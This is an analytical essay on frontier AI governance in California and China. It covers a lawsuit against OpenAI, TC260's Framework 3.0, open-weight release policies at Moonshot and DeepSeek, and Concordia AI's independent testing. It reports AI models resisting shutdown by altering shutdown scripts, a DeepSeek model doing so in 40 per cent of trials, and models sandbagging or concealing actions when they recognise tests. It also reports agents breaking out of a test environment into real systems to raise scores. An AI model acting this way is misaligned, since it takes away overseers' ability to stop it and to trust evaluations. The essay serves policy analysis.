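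The state relied on two laws that are not specific to AI. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. This partly supports the view that governments can handle new dangers with existing law. But Bonta's office announced its investigation only in September, after the damage, and a court may take much longer to decide what OpenAI should have done.

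The fines could be small. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court found one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled, which would make the total far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he is seeking a court order to make it change its practices. The order would be the most useful remedy for safety, since it could cover future tests.

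According to Xinhua, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If those figures are right, anyone who relied on the company's voluntary disclosures knew of about a third of the incidents, and other developers could not learn from the rest.

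OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. If he is right that the problem is general, a rule that applies to all the laboratories would address it much better than a judgment against one.

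### China's third framework

On 14 September, a week before the UN panel's brief, TC260 published the third version of its voluntary guidance. The CAC supervised the work, and one of its technical centres helped write the guidance, according to Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already beginning to optimise and improve itself, and asks whether AI development could move beyond human prediction and control. In 2024, TC260's experts had discussed an AI system that copied itself and sought power as a future possibility.

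A separate box deals with unexpected autonomous behaviour. Some models have refused to shut down, and have altered or disabled the script meant to stop them. Others have recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions. In the last example, models broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name OpenAI, but this example closely matches the July incident.

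The box raises a problem for China's own procedure, because a good score in the filing tests is weaker evidence of how a model will behave with the public if the model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. TC260 has warned in general terms that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

TC260 also lists ways agents can go wrong. People may give an agent too many permissions, or someone may steal its identity. It may misunderstand its task, use a tool that an attacker has altered, or rely on a false memory. A nine-page appendix sets out a framework for managing these risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new emphasis in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), saying that an agent's actions online can now have effects in the physical world.

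TC260 kept the measures it used in 2025 to grade risks: how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. Regulators should then choose countermeasures that match the grade. This combines rules for uses with rules for models, and would let officials treat an agent more strictly in a hospital than in a game. The grade depends heavily on how officials weigh the measures. An unreleased model has no public users, so a grade based mostly on scale of use could be low even if the model is very good at hacking.

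The framework also encourages regulatory sandboxes for supervised trials. TC260 wants officials to leave room for mistakes but act promptly against threats to the public, national security or human survival. Before approving a trial of hacking agents, an official would have to check that the test environment is isolated, because OpenAI had also meant to contain its evaluation.

### Advice and duty

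The new framework is voluntary. Wen described it as guidance rather than mandatory law, but also as a ruler regulators can use to measure companies. A company that ignores it breaks no law by doing so, but may therefore face more difficulty with the CAC. By early December 2026, Chinese rules for frontier dangers were at very different stages.

| Measure | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Filing of public AI services | Duty | Content and people's rights |
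| Ethics reviews of AI projects | Duty | Risks that each committee considers, with detailed standards planned |
| Framework 3.0 | Advice | A wide range, including loss of control and attacks by agents |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | Under construction since July | Content, reliability, fairness and privacy |
| Export controls on AI technology | Draft | Transfers of technology abroad |

The two duties gave officials some power over developers, while the most relevant discussion of frontier risks remained advice.

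Officials have acknowledged some of the gaps. In CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's technical centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests of models' safeguards and also lacked such tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Outside verification would deal with a serious weakness of the filing procedure, which lets companies score their own tests.

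### Is China now screening for dangerous capabilities?

Compliance Week's *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (August 2026) claims in its title that China already has what it needs to control frontier models. Mythos is the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington. China's filing procedure does let the CAC keep a public AI service off the market, but it is less clear whether officials use it to check for hacking skills, knowledge of biological weapons or resistance to human control.

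The new benchmark suggests that regulators were not giving these dangers priority in the summer of 2026. On 13 July, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help build it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks, the same number as the filing tests, and will include attempts to get around a model's safeguards. None of the six dimensions is specifically about how a model could help an attacker. The value alignment tests might cover an agent that disobeys instructions, depending on how the designers interpret "value alignment".

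Chinese officials have since focused more on frontier risks. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology. But a public warning doesn't require anyone to test a model, and there is no public record of the CAC holding back a model because of a dangerous capability.

The China specialist Graham Webster takes a more generous view of what officials know. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he argues that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That would follow if officials had assessed the three models for frontier dangers, but without such an assessment their inaction would be weak evidence of how dangerous the models are.

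### The trouble with open weights

Open weights weaken the filing procedure in a more basic way, because the controls on a company's own servers do not come with a downloaded copy. TC260 acknowledged in September that users may remove, weaken or get around an open model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot update every copy. (It criticised closed models too, because outsiders find it hard to inspect their safety rules.)

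China still has strong reasons to allow open releases. Webster points out that they bring Chinese technology into companies around the world, attract investors and talented staff, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also help companies that cannot get enough advanced chips to serve every user themselves. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, but also for better measures against loss of control.

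Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will end open releases, because running the best models takes expensive hardware and the Chinese internet is already heavily monitored. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change officials' minds. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, also expects that China may decide some models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests a middle course, in which officials would apply different rules to different grades of open model.

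The export controls China proposed in October could become part of such a system. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had discussed options since June, ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft covering 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters, and accepted comments until 15 November.

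Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models online, including through websites and apps. The controls would apply when a company transferred the technology itself. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster, which said open-source releases would receive a licence automatically. On 22 October, a state-linked account announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

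An automatic licence gives officials a record of what a company is publishing, but nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous. The controls also fit the risks poorly. A company that licenses a model to one foreign customer might face extra requirements, even though it can bind that customer with a contract. A company that publishes the weights can never take them back, but would get its licence automatically. This suggests that the drafters were more concerned with keeping control of valuable technology than with preventing misuse, although the government has mentioned both.

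Exempting online access makes more sense for safety, since a developer can monitor its customers and withdraw a hosted model. The US government had done the reverse in June, using export controls to cut off foreigners from two of Anthropic's hosted models. China's draft could become more useful if officials later stopped issuing automatic licences for models above a certain level of danger, but they would first need a way to measure that level.

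### Moonshot removes hacking material

While officials debated, companies made voluntary changes that they could reverse on their own. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its most advanced models until it had added safeguards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026).

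To make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

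Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot therefore made its new model somewhat worse at hacking than it could have been, but still far better than the old one. Much of the skill probably came from general programming and reasoning ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

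Since 2024, TC260 has advised developers to keep sensitive material about weapons out of their training data. Moonshot's result suggests that the same method gives limited protection when applied to hacking. It might work better for biological weapons if the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but a hacking test cannot show whether it does. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model on the missing material.

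### DeepSeek separates two kinds of release

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new policy on severe risks. The company will approve a model's online service and the publication of its weights separately, so a model that is safe enough for DeepSeek's website may not be available to download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will assess four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These closely resemble the four dangers in the EU's code of practice.

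*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's staff will assess what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether safeguards can reduce the risk enough. For an open release, they must repeat the tests without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers. They then compare the model in each area with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones.

| Level | The model's position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
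|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

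Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its score of 81 per cent, is the strongest open model at hacking, and the best closed model scores 95 per cent. A new DeepSeek model that scored 85 per cent would be at L2 for cyberattacks, even if it were at L1 in biology. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of a fixed score, but the comparison would work roughly this way.

If Moonshot had published the version that scored 90.5, the same DeepSeek model would be weaker than the strongest open model and would fall to L1. DeepSeek could then release it under the standard procedure, without the special analysis or the committee's approval. The rule for DeepSeek therefore becomes looser as other companies become less careful about what they release.

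The argument for this arrangement is that DeepSeek adds little danger by publishing a model when criminals can already download a better one. That is often true of a single release, but the new model may be cheaper to run or easier to alter. A second model also gives attackers another option if the first has a weakness they can exploit in only one area. The standard rises with each more capable open release. The red lines set a limit that can stay fixed, but DeepSeek requires analysis against them only from L2.

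DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when it sees a need. The company also requires the people who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases. China's binding measures on ethics reviews, issued in April, already required companies to set up committees, which may have encouraged DeepSeek to use one here. The measures did not require it to compare models or to test them without filters.

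This is a substantial improvement on simply publishing everything. Still, the same company will write the tests, judge the results and gain from the release. With each future model, DeepSeek will publish a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for release, but it has not promised to publish the full safety analysis for its most capable models. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

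### Who compares the results?

Moonshot and DeepSeek have tried different solutions to the same problem. A third developer, Zhipu AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to Concordia AI. Sabel and Zeitlin's theory depends on this kind of variety, because nobody yet knows which method works best. TC260's framework sets a broad common goal, and its yearly revision lets officials use what companies learn.

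Peer review is still the missing step. Moonshot and DeepSeek do not have to justify their decisions to each other, including Moonshot's decision to publish a model that scored 81 per cent on a hacking test and DeepSeek's choice of levels. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested in September that industry bodies could collect case studies and share news of incidents. That would help companies learn about one another's problems, but would not require them to justify their decisions.

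Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, comes closest to filling the gap. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models independently of their developers and turns the results into risk indices. It tracks misuse, such as help with an attack, separately from loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, a difference that a single overall score could have hidden.

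Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced the break-in. In August, Concordia reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise might come from changes between the two versions, so it does not directly measure how much more dangerous the models became.

In late November, Concordia published a test that showed why filters matter. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's safeguards, and in 12 per cent with them. The safeguards thus prevented about 70 per cent of the attempts. Suppose someone tries to shut the model down five times under similar conditions, and each trial is independent. The chance of at least one attempt to interfere is:

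Without safeguards: 1 − 0.60⁵ ≈ 92 per cent

With safeguards: 1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47 per cent

A person who downloads the weights gets the model without those safeguards. Even the hosted version would be unreliable for tasks where people must be able to stop it. However, the test measured attempts in an artificial situation, and the rates may be quite different in ordinary use.

DeepSeek published its policy, including the requirement to test without filters, about a week later. The timing suggests outside testing may have had some influence, but a 12-page policy with a new committee probably took longer than a week to prepare. Concordia's influence on the content is clearer, since DeepSeek refers to red lines that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

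That influence also complicates Concordia's role as a checker, because it would be judging a company partly against standards it helped write. INPO did the same for nuclear operators, but it could inspect their plants and make their chief executives answer to one another for bad grades. Concordia can publish a bad result, but DeepSeek doesn't have to reply.
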